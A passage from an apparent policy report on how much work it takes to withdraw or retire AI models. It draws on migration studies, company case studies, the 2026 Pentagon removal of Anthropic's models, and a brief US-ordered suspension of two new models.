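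How firm a shutdown date is may matter as well as how far away it is. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, it published an earliest possible shutdown date. It later set a firm date of 31 March 2026, then moved it to 1 June. Developers made a steady 23 to 29 migration commits a week from February to July, with no rush around either date. In the week after Anthropic shut down Claude 3.5 Haiku on 62 days' notice, developers made 25 times as many such commits as in a typical week before the shutdown. Kim can't tell whether Google's shutdown was really gradual or the projects depended less on the model.

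The closest precedents for the retirement of Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January are the four Claude retirements with 60 to 62 days' notice, where 79% to 97% of the matched commits came late. Anthropic and resellers could therefore expect most requests for help in the weeks after the shutdown. These figures don't apply to a sudden order to withdraw a model, because Kim studied only planned retirements and the formula is undefined for zero days' notice.

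### A few dependants can account for most of the work

Most migrations in Kim's data were small. The median one changed 2 files, adding 14 lines and deleting 6. The size depended heavily on how the project used the model, which Kim inferred from the changed code. Prompt-only projects just send text to the model and use its answer. Agents let the model call tools, and retrieval projects look up documents for the model to use. The remaining projects had fine-tuned the retired model.

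Multiplying the number of migrations of each type by the median number of added lines gives a rough idea of where the work lies:

| Type of project | Migrations | Median files changed | Median lines added | Migrations × lines | Share of lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | 3,056 | 2 | 6 | 18,336 | 13.0% |
| Agent | 506 | 5 | 63 | 31,878 | 22.6% |
| Retrieval | 307 | 7 | 155 | 47,585 | 33.8% |
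| Fine-tuned | 62 | 14 | 693 | 42,966 | 30.5% |
| All | 3,931 | | | 140,765 | 100% |

The 62 fine-tuned projects are less than 2% of the total but account for about 30% of the lines, while the prompt-only projects are 78% of the total and account for 13%. A government that compared two models by counting their dependants could easily misjudge which is harder to withdraw.

The exact shares are uncertain. Multiplying a median by a count doesn't give a true total, because a few enormous commits could outweigh all the others. The results also change if you use only the migrations that the two researchers confirmed as genuine. In that much smaller set, the median was 7 lines for prompt-only projects and between 224 and 411 for the other three types. The fine-tuned projects' share of the work then falls to between 4% and 11%, because agents and retrieval projects appear to need much more work.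 But the prompt-only projects still account for only 6% to 10%. It is safe to conclude that a small group of complex dependants accounts for most of the work, but less clear which kind of complexity adds the most.

Makers of fine-tuned products also have to train a replacement model, which is work that doesn't appear as lines of code. They may soon be unable to do this with the same provider. According to OpenAI, even active customers won't be able to start new fine-tuning jobs on its self-serve platform from 6 January 2027. Eight days later, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with customers' fine-tunes of them. Anyone still relying on one of those fine-tunes would have to get the same results with a prompt or train a model elsewhere.

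Kim also found that developers edited source code, not just settings or documentation, in 94% of migrations, and takes this to mean that the model's name was hard-coded. The share among all products is probably lower, since most changes that leave no public trace are to settings. The name was usually in one file, but in 26% of migrations developers had to change it in three or more.

Projects that already had an abstraction layer changed a median of 4 files and added a median of 20 lines, while those without one changed 2 files and added 8. These medians don't support Kim's conclusion that a layer makes migration easier. However, the projects with a layer may be larger and more complicated, so a fair test would compare projects of the same type. Only 3% of migrations were in projects with an existing layer. Another 4% added one during the migration, which took a median of 164 lines.

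Kim's results are for hosted models. For models that projects download and run themselves, the closest evidence is from *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026), which compared successive releases of open-source projects. Only 14% of new releases changed which models the project used. Of 1,426 changes, 89% added a model, 8% removed one and 3% replaced one with another. Among projects whose number of models grew, the median project doubled its count.

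Developers therefore have little practice in replacing downloaded models, and there are few past cases to estimate the work from. Old models may also stay in the code after they stop being useful. Developers mentioned only 17% of removals in their commit messages and other notes, so anyone counting dependants should check whether a project still runs a model before assuming it would need a replacement.

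### Work that the code doesn't show

A commit that changes one line may follow weeks of testing, or none at all. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes the lengthy testing involved when the search company Tursio moved its product off GPT-4-32k. The product turns questions in plain English into database searches, and each question triggers an average of 33 calls to language models.

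With the old prompts, 98% of Tursio's tests passed on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. The remaining failures were hard to fix. The new models invented column names, left out sorting instructions that GPT-4-32k had inferred, and treated a column called TIMES_LATE as being about dates. GPT-4.5-preview also added messages that Tursio's software couldn't read. The developers rewrote the prompts, some of which grew from a few lines to a page, until every test passed on GPT-4.1. The first migration took a couple of months. After they built a set of 110 test questions from real use, they expected later migrations to take a couple of weeks.

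Tursio had to migrate twice in quick succession because it first moved to GPT-4.5-preview, which OpenAI then retired on three months' notice. OpenAI warns that it may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice, so a product that moves to one may soon be back on the list of affected dependants.

**Prompts.** How well a prompt works on a new model depends on both the old model and the new one, and the evidence on the typical loss is mixed. *PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested prompts for GPT-4o on other models, using short programming problems. With GPT-4o's prompt, OpenAI's o3 scored 92.3%, which was above GPT-4o's own 91.1% but below the 98.4% that o3 reached with the best prompt found for it. On the open-weight Llama 3.1 70B, the score fell to 68.7%, and adapting the prompt automatically raised it only to 79.9%.

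Other tests found smaller effects. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that using a prompt optimised for a different model lowered accuracy on a reasoning test by an average of 1.4%. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found that some newer models did better with prompts optimised for other models. One such prompt raised the share of chess puzzles that DeepSeek V4 Pro solved from 14.5% to 17.6%. These studies tested prompts that a program had tuned for one model, so handwritten prompts that were never optimised may lose less performance when moved to another model.

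*A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* reports that general instructions transferred reliably between models, but rules about the exact form of the output needed adapting. An automatic method did as well as prompts written by experts and needed 97% less manual trial and error. Rewriting prompts may therefore take less work, but the work of checking the results is harder to avoid.

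A model that is better overall can still be worse at something a particular product needs. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 test questions, 50 times each. They counted a newer model as reliably worse on a question if its share of correct answers was at least 20 percentage points lower than the older model's and the drop was too large to be chance. Even when a newer model's average score rose, it was reliably worse on 4.4% to 8.3% of the questions.

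Part of the problem was again the format of the answers. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the score on an instruction-following test fell by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points when the marking ignored small differences in formatting. A program that requires an exact format could fail even where a person reading the answers might not notice any change.

Xu and Wu chose tests that were neither very easy nor impossible for the models, so a typical product may see fewer changes. But their method shows why checking for changes takes a lot of work. The models' answers vary from one attempt to the next, so none of the 457 reliable changes they found, in either direction, could have been confirmed from a single answer per model. Few developers in Kim's data seem to have done this checking. Only 4.5% of the matched commit messages mentioned any kind of evaluation or regression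 tests, and 8% of commits changed a prompt.

**Finding a permitted replacement.** For a large company, choosing the new model can take more work than changing the code. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a service that answers questions for call-centre staff. The service handles 5.3 million chats a month in six regions.

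Verint first ruled out many models because of bias, privacy, licensing, cost or regional availability. Of the eleven that remained, two couldn't reliably produce the XML format the product needs, three didn't show a clear improvement over the old model, and one was too slow. To check the comparison, three people graded 146 answers by hand and used the results to estimate how often an automatic grader was wrong.

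Claude Haiku 4.5, from the same provider as the old model, scored highest for correctness. But it was available in only one of the four regions outside the US that Verint listed, and it cost more. Verint chose Qwen3-32B for most of the service and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for questions that involve files, so two models from other providers replaced the withdrawn one. The old prompt worked well on the new models, and three ways of adapting it did not clearly improve the results.

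Tursio's main problem was its prompts, while Verint's problems were almost entirely elsewhere, so a single average for the work of migration would describe neither. Both accounts come from the companies themselves and cover one product each. Verint says it faces such a change about once a year for each model and has more than a dozen products that use language models.

### What to record on each edge

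Most of these costs depend on how a product uses a model, so the information belongs on the edge between them. To estimate the work, the format for entries described earlier needs some extra fields, shown here for Example Helpdesk's chatbot and its link to Claude Opus 4.5:

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Way of using the model | Prompt-only | Gives a first guess at the size of the code change |
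| Where the model is named | One settings file | Shows how many places need editing |
| Shutdown date on this route | 22 January 2027 | Sets the deadline |
| Required output | Plain text | An exact format makes hidden failures more likely |
| Limits on a replacement | Servers in the EU; answers within two seconds | May rule out the obvious successor |
| Tests | 200 graded questions | Shortens the check of a new model |
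| Fallback | None | Determines whether the product fails at once |
| Contact | The support team's shared address | Makes sure that a warning reaches someone |

A host's shutdown date can be earlier or later than the developer's. In Microsoft's schedule for its Azure cloud, GPT-4.1 had a retirement date of 14 October 2026, three months before OpenAI's date. GPT-5 was due to last until February 2027 on Azure, but OpenAI will shut it down on 11 December 2026. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 can run on Azure until October 2027, a year after the base model's retirement date there. A program can track OpenAI's dates automatically through OpenAI's API, which returns a shutdown date for each model that has one.

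The contact field matters because the provider's email may go to the account of a contractor who left long ago. Kim found several developers who learned of a retirement only when their requests failed.

An outsider can fill in the first two fields, and sometimes the required output, from public code. The rest usually has to come from the product's maker. A provider could ask for it in the email that announces a retirement, starting with accounts that use a fine-tuned model, since it can already identify them.

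With these fields, you can sort the dependants into a few groups instead of estimating the work for each one precisely. Prompt-only products with good tests and no unusual limits need little more than a warning. Agents, retrieval products and products that require an exact format may need months, so their owners should be told first. Fine-tuned products without a fallback may need an extension. OpenAI, for example, sometimes sells dedicated capacity that keeps a model available to one customer after the model's shutdown date. Any total for the whole map should then be raised to account for dependants the map misses.

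Nobody seems to have tested whether a map with these fields predicts the work of withdrawal. Kim measured migrations after they had happened and worked backwards to the properties of each project. A direct test would record a prediction for each product before a model is retired and compare it with the hours the product's developers later reported. Hours would be a better measure than lines of code, since Tursio's months of work might appear in the code as a modest edit to some prompts.

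### Estimating for a model that has no dependants yet

Before releasing a model, a developer may want to know how hard it would be to withdraw later. Nobody has built on the model yet, so there are no dependents to map. The nearest evidence is the map of the model it will replace.

This works because most products stay with the same provider. Kim's data include 2,236 commit messages that named the new model. In 68% to 74% of these migrations, developers stayed with the provider that had retired the old model, typically moving to the successor it recommended. Another 16% added a second provider alongside the first, and 8% switched completely. Developers whose product had broken were no more likely to leave. Platforms can also pass the provider's recommendation on to their customers, as Make did when it told users of Claude Sonnet 4 to switch to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

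*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) suggests some reasons for this loyalty. Moving to another provider can mean losing saved conversations, setting up coding agents and their permissions again, and replacing in-house tests written for one model's behaviour. Switching can still be worthwhile if the savings are large enough, as they were for Verint.

Suppose 1,000 products use the old model. If about 70% stay with the provider, the new model could inherit up to 700 of them, along with their types, required formats and limits. The real number will probably be lower because some will move to a different model from the same provider. For example, users of Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved to both Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Haiku 4.5.

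A new model can also gain dependants from several old ones. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for six models that it will shut down between December 2026 and April 2027, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 nano. To estimate Luna's future dependants, you would have to combine the six models' maps and count each product only once.

The old map will be wrong in some predictable ways. It can't include products that only the new model makes possible, such as agents that work unattended for longer than the old model could. It may also show too many fine-tuned products, because OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning.

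The inherited dependants also take time to move to the new model. In Kim's study, the median migration came 158 days after the provider announced the old model's retirement. If the provider had to withdraw the new model soon after launch, many products would not have moved to it yet, and those that had could return to the old model while it was still running. Withdrawal would be much harder once the provider had shut down the old model.

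## Checking the estimates against real withdrawals

Two forced withdrawals in 2026 allow a rough check on such estimates. The US Defense Department spent about seven months removing Anthropic's models from its systems. In June the US government made Anthropic disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer on the day the order arrived. Neither withdrawal seems to have started from a map of dependants, so the cases can only show whether a map would have identified what later took time.

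### What the Defense Department knew beforehand

In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* The defence software company Palantir hosted Claude on secure military networks and built it into its Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyse intelligence and find targets. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

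The talks broke down, and on 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase out existing uses, according to the law firm Taft's bulletin *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also barred military contractors and their partners from any commercial activity with Anthropic, as Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reported. The government later limited this ban to work on defence contracts.

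The department knew about its largest dependency. Two weeks before the order, an official conceded that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly because other companies' models were "just behind" for specialised government work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). At the time, no other company's models were running on the classified systems.

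Public spending records showed almost none of this. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) found a single Anthropic contract on the government's spending website, a State Department award of $18,960. The Defense Department's own agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, wasn't listed. A search for Anthropic's name also wouldn't show what the department spends on Claude through Palantir.

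Contractors' use of Claude was harder to see, even for the department. The department ordered contractors to assess and report their reliance on Anthropic only after announcing the ban, according to a March report in Air Force Times.

### Why six months became seven

The deadline moved twice. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August. On 6 March, Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, signed a memo giving all units and contractors 180 days, until 2 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) describes an almost identical memo from 2 April, which restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September.

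| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump and Hegseth announce the ban | 0 |
| 6 March | First memo from Davies | 7 |
| 2 April | Second memo from Davies | 34 |
| 21 May | The Air Force issues its own order | 83 |
| 9 July | The Air Force Research Laboratory writes to its contractors | 132 |
| 1 August | Those contractors' inventories are due | 155 |
| 10 September | An official says about 90% of classified work has moved | 195 |
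| 29 September | Final deadline | 214 |
| 5 October | The BBC reports that use has ended | 220 |

Passing the order down took much of the time. The Air Force took seven weeks after the second memo to produce an order less than a page long, and its research laboratory sent contractors a formal notice seven weeks after that. Some contractors had heard earlier, but the laboratory's deadline for finding out who used Claude came 155 days into the 214-day period.

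The first memo allowed exemptions, but only Davies could grant them, and only for critical national security work with no viable alternative, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Units seeking one also had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) reports that officials were to start removal with the most critical systems, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. A government contracts lawyer told Alper to expect many exemption requests. There seems to be no public figure for how many units asked or how many exemptions Davies granted.

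Applying these rules required information that a good map would contain. Davies needed to know what a system used Claude for and whether anything could replace it before deciding on an exemption. Officials needed to know which critical systems contained Claude so that they could put those first.

### How contractors had to look for Claude

The ban rested on two laws. On 26 March, a federal judge suspended the designation made under one of them. The other law stayed in force, and *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026), a July guide from the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out what that law generally requires of contractors. They must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they use the banned product to perform a covered contract. If they find that they do, they must report it within three business days and plan how to reduce the risk.

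Large contractors passed the search on to their suppliers. In April, General Atomics' *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026) told suppliers to review the department's memo and their orders from the company, and to answer any questions quickly and accurately. Some of the questionnaires that Mayer Brown saw would have produced a fair dependency map. They asked whether:

- the supplier itself used Anthropic's products, APIs or models;
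- anything it delivered contained them;
- any of its own subcontractors used them;
- it could remove them completely, and by when.

However, there was no standard form. Offices of the same agency sent different questions with different deadlines, and several large contractors wrote their own versions. A company with several customers could receive multiple incompatible forms in one week. One certificate was so badly worded that a contractor could arguably tick either box. Many of the questionnaires cited the law against false statements, so a careless answer carried legal risk. Friedman and Leiserson had warned of the same problem with AI bills of materials.

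A contractor with an accurate inventory could have answered most of these questions in a day or two. A contractor without one had to ask its suppliers. Breaking Defense points out that software companies subcontract to one another so often that users may not know an application relies on Anthropic.

A ban can also cover software that would keep working after a withdrawal. A court brief that TechNet and other trade associations filed in support of Anthropic (TechNet, 2026) gives the example of code that Claude helped to write. Such code keeps running after a company loses access to Claude, so it isn't a dependant in the sense used here. Yet the associations' members thought the ban might cover it, and often couldn't tell which parts of their software Claude had written. No bill of materials records which code a model wrote. A government that wants to ban a model should say whether the ban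 covers the model's past output, because searching for that output could take longer than all the other work of complying.

### When Maven stopped using Claude

Officials and news reports disagree about when the military's most important Claude system changed models.

On 17 March, Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) quoted Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying that it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran. Three days later, a Marine Corps colonel said his service would not use Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. He was describing the department's policy, so his statement doesn't show that anyone had removed the model. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's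 Claude* (2026), a weaker source than the others, reported that the department was still testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI across its classified systems on 8 June.

On 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, and that all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If both Michael and Tech Times are right, Maven probably changed models in the summer.

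The BBC's sources gave a different impression. The BBC reported on 5 October that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, and attributed the delay to Claude's presence in several systems, according to the South Korean news story *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese account of the BBC's reporting, adds that several sources said the military had used Claude for intelligence work until early October, including in operations against Iran.

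These accounts may be compatible. The sources may have been describing the tenth of classified work that hadn't moved by September, or parts of Maven may have kept using Claude after its main model changed. On 11 October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said only that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude without any operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*), which doesn't settle whether the accounts conflict. Both Michael and Sankar had reasons to describe the change as easy. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, and Sankar told the same interviewer that the ability to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth.

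"Maven uses Claude" is too coarse an entry for a platform with many workflows. A dated entry for each system and model would resolve this. Michael's 90% is similarly imprecise because he didn't say whether he was counting systems, users or requests. If the remaining 10% contained the most complicated systems, it could have accounted for much more than 10% of the work.

### What took the time

**Changing the model.** A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple, and the magazine said it would take minutes. The software around the model took longer to change. People familiar with Maven told Air Force Times that Maven used prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Developers elsewhere in the department expected to lose agents they had built to search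 large amounts of data. This fits Kim's findings on agents. A map that recorded how each system used Claude would have identified these systems.

Every replacement needed security approval to run on a classified network. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office on a classified network takes months.

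The department finished sooner than Saunders's figure suggests. It may have hurried the approvals, or a new model inside an already approved system may need less checking than a new system. OpenAI also had a head start, because within hours of the ban it had announced an agreement to put its models on the classified networks. A map could have recorded that any replacement needed approval and that no other model had it yet. For the classified systems, this was probably the most useful fact to know in advance.

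**Retraining people.** Experienced users know which requests Claude handles badly and which of its answers need checking. Kahn worries that they will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. Retraining has no obvious end date, so the seven months probably don't include all of it.

Some staff deliberately delayed removing Claude. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to go slowly in the hope of a settlement before the deadline, and a Pentagon technologist said that colleagues were still using Claude to build new workflows. Contractors had to choose between moving quickly to a competitor and removing Claude in a way that would let them bring it back. Delaying wasn't unreasonable, since the appeals court upheld the ban only in late September, days before the final deadline (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*,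 2026). Nobody can predict from a map of components how a court will rule or how staff will respond to an unpopular order.

A complete map probably wouldn't have made the whole removal much faster, though it could have saved the contractors weeks of questionnaires. Finding the dependants wasn't the main problem for the systems that took longest to remove. Those seem to have been classified ones, and Michael could hardly have estimated the share that had moved unless officials already had some idea of the total.

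### How the forecasts turned out

Several people predicted the work at the start, which allows a comparison with what happened.

| Forecast | Made by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the model is simple | A source close to Palantir | Maven probably took at least three months |
| More than a month before the move can start | Cameron Stanley | Plausible, since tests continued in June |
| 12 to 18 months to certify a replacement system | Joe Saunders | The department reported finishing in about seven months |
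| Minimal impact on the company | Lockheed Martin | No public account |
| At least six months to replace Claude in some cases | TechNet and other trade associations | No public account |

Lockheed Martin, the largest contractor to comment, said it expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single company's language model (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'*). The statement came a week after the ban, before the department had asked contractors for inventories. Lockheed may have had good records of its own, but it could hardly have checked all its suppliers by then. Even a company with several approved models can find that a particular workflow runs on only one of them.

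Smaller companies also moved early. One investor said that ten of the defence start-ups it had backed were already replacing Claude for military work in early March, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. But TechNet told the court that many member companies had found no viable substitute for some of their uses of Claude. The associations had reason to make the burden sound heavy, just as Lockheed had reason to reassure its main customer. Both accounts could be true of different companies, and the "fallback" field on a map is meant to record roughly this difference.

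Michael later drew the same lesson about the department, saying that, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, relying on one model had been a mistake. According to Sankar, the military now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and application developers choose among them. The military can therefore cope more easily with losing any one model, but a map of which applications depend on which models is harder to keep current.

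### The sudden loss of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June suspension gave nobody time to prepare. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, three days after the models launched, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government cited national security and gave no details. Anthropic believed the cause was a reported way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and it considered the bypass minor.

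The order barred access by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. It had a list of its accounts, but an account's billing address doesn't show the nationality of the people using it, let alone that of the people using a product built on it. No record of models and components would have supplied that information.

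Koopman (2026), in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, reports that the British government asked to be exempted from the ban and that White House officials signalled there was "zero chance" of it. Defense Department units, by contrast, had a procedure for requesting more time.

Access returned on 1 July, after 19 days. Meanwhile, customers could use Anthropic's other models, which the order didn't affect. A product that had just switched from an older Claude model to Fable 5 could probably switch back by restoring the old identifier. Few products would have depended on a three-day-old model, since developers in Kim's study typically took months to migrate. But early adopters move faster, and any feature that only the new models could support had no replacement.

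There seems to be no reliable count of the products that failed. Anthropic objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that figure is how many people the model had reached, not how many relied on it. Its apology to customers confirms that there was some disruption but doesn't indicate how much. Anthropic could find out from its logs, which would show the accounts that sent requests to the two models before the order, which of those moved to another Claude model within a day, and which sent nothing until July.

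The suspension would have been much worse if it had come after the older models were retired, or if the order had covered every Anthropic model, as the Defense Department's ban did.

### Dependence that isn't in any component list

Some Pentagon staff depended on Claude without having built anything on it. After the ban, some of them went back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel, an official told Air Force Times. The same task now took longer, but a map of products would not show this because no software had failed.

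Private subscriptions can hide this kind of dependence from an employer. An official told Vincent that they paid for Claude at home and finished in 20 minutes work that would take four hours on government systems. Claude accounts for only part of the difference, because the department's own AI platform gave staff no API access, no way to build agents and no connection to their email. But the difference suggests why people may keep using a model that their employer has removed.

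Removing a tool can also reveal who relied on it most. Kahn expects the change to be hardest for people with the most customised ways of working. There are few of them, and counting accounts weights each one the same as someone who asks Claude one question a month. Usage logs would help identify them, and so would asking each team which tasks it could no longer do on time. Before a planned withdrawal, an organisation could turn the model off for a day and have staff note what they couldn't do.

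### Removing open-weight models

Everything so far concerns models that a provider could switch off. The November 2026 House report that mentioned Cursor's plans also warned that it would take years to remove Chinese models from American companies' products later. This is a forecast, and the removal of Claude can't confirm it.

The warning is worth taking seriously. The Defense Department needed seven months to remove one American company's models from organisations that the department could command or refuse to pay, even though the company had a list of its direct customers. Nobody has such a list for an open-weight model. Most companies that run one don't work for the government, and their copies would keep working, so no error message would reveal them.

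"Years" could still overstate the work for many of these companies. A product that only sends text to a Chinese model and displays the answer may need only a new model and some testing. Finding the last forgotten copies, and the fine-tunes whose uploaders never named a parent model, would take longer, and how long would depend on how complete the removal had to be. A government could ask for all new products to be free of the models within a year and accept that some old products would still use them, but if it set a date for total removal, it could not know whether it had succeeded.

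### Comparing the cases

The February order also covered civilian agencies, but on 3 April the General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, restored Anthropic's products to their previous status, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Counting that reversal separately gives four cases.

| Case | Known beforehand | Time taken | Main cause of delay | What a map could have added |
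|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified military systems | Maven and other major uses | About seven months | Rebuilding workflows; probably security approval | The kind of use, and the lack of any approved substitute |
| Defence contractors | Little, until the department asked | Deadline of seven months; results unpublished | Inventories, inconsistent forms and legal doubt | Most of the inventory |
| Civilian agencies | Not clear from public records | Reversed after 35 days | Not applicable | A list of uses that could safely wait |
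| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic's own accounts | Immediate; reversed after 19 days | None, as Anthropic switched the models off | Products without a fallback, but not users' nationality |

Four withdrawals are too few to support an average or a formula. They also aren't independent, since the same government ordered all four, against the same company, within four months. All involved hosted models. None had a comparison group with a good map, so they can't show how much time a map saves.

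These withdrawals show that the length of a withdrawal depends heavily on who decides when the model is shut off. The Defense Department gave the order and was also the main user, so it could keep Claude running and move the deadline when the work fell behind. Anthropic's customers in June had no such choice. An estimate of the work therefore needs to state whether the old model will stay available until the work is finished. If it won't, the first step is to estimate how many products will be broken on the first day, and the second is to estimate the hours needed to repair them.

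Two of the four withdrawals ended within five weeks. Anyone with a tested fallback could have switched to it and waited, instead of working on a permanent replacement they might not have needed. It therefore makes sense to record temporary fallbacks separately from permanent replacements, because a cheaper model that answers only the simplest questions may be acceptable for three weeks but not for a year.

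The contractors' inventories could be a much better test than these four cases. Some of the questionnaires asked suppliers whether they could remove Claude and how long it would take. The department and its main contractors could compare these predictions with the dates on which each supplier certified removal. That could show whether products with a fallback moved off Claude faster, and whether the amount of work depended more on the code, the approvals or the number of intermediate suppliers.
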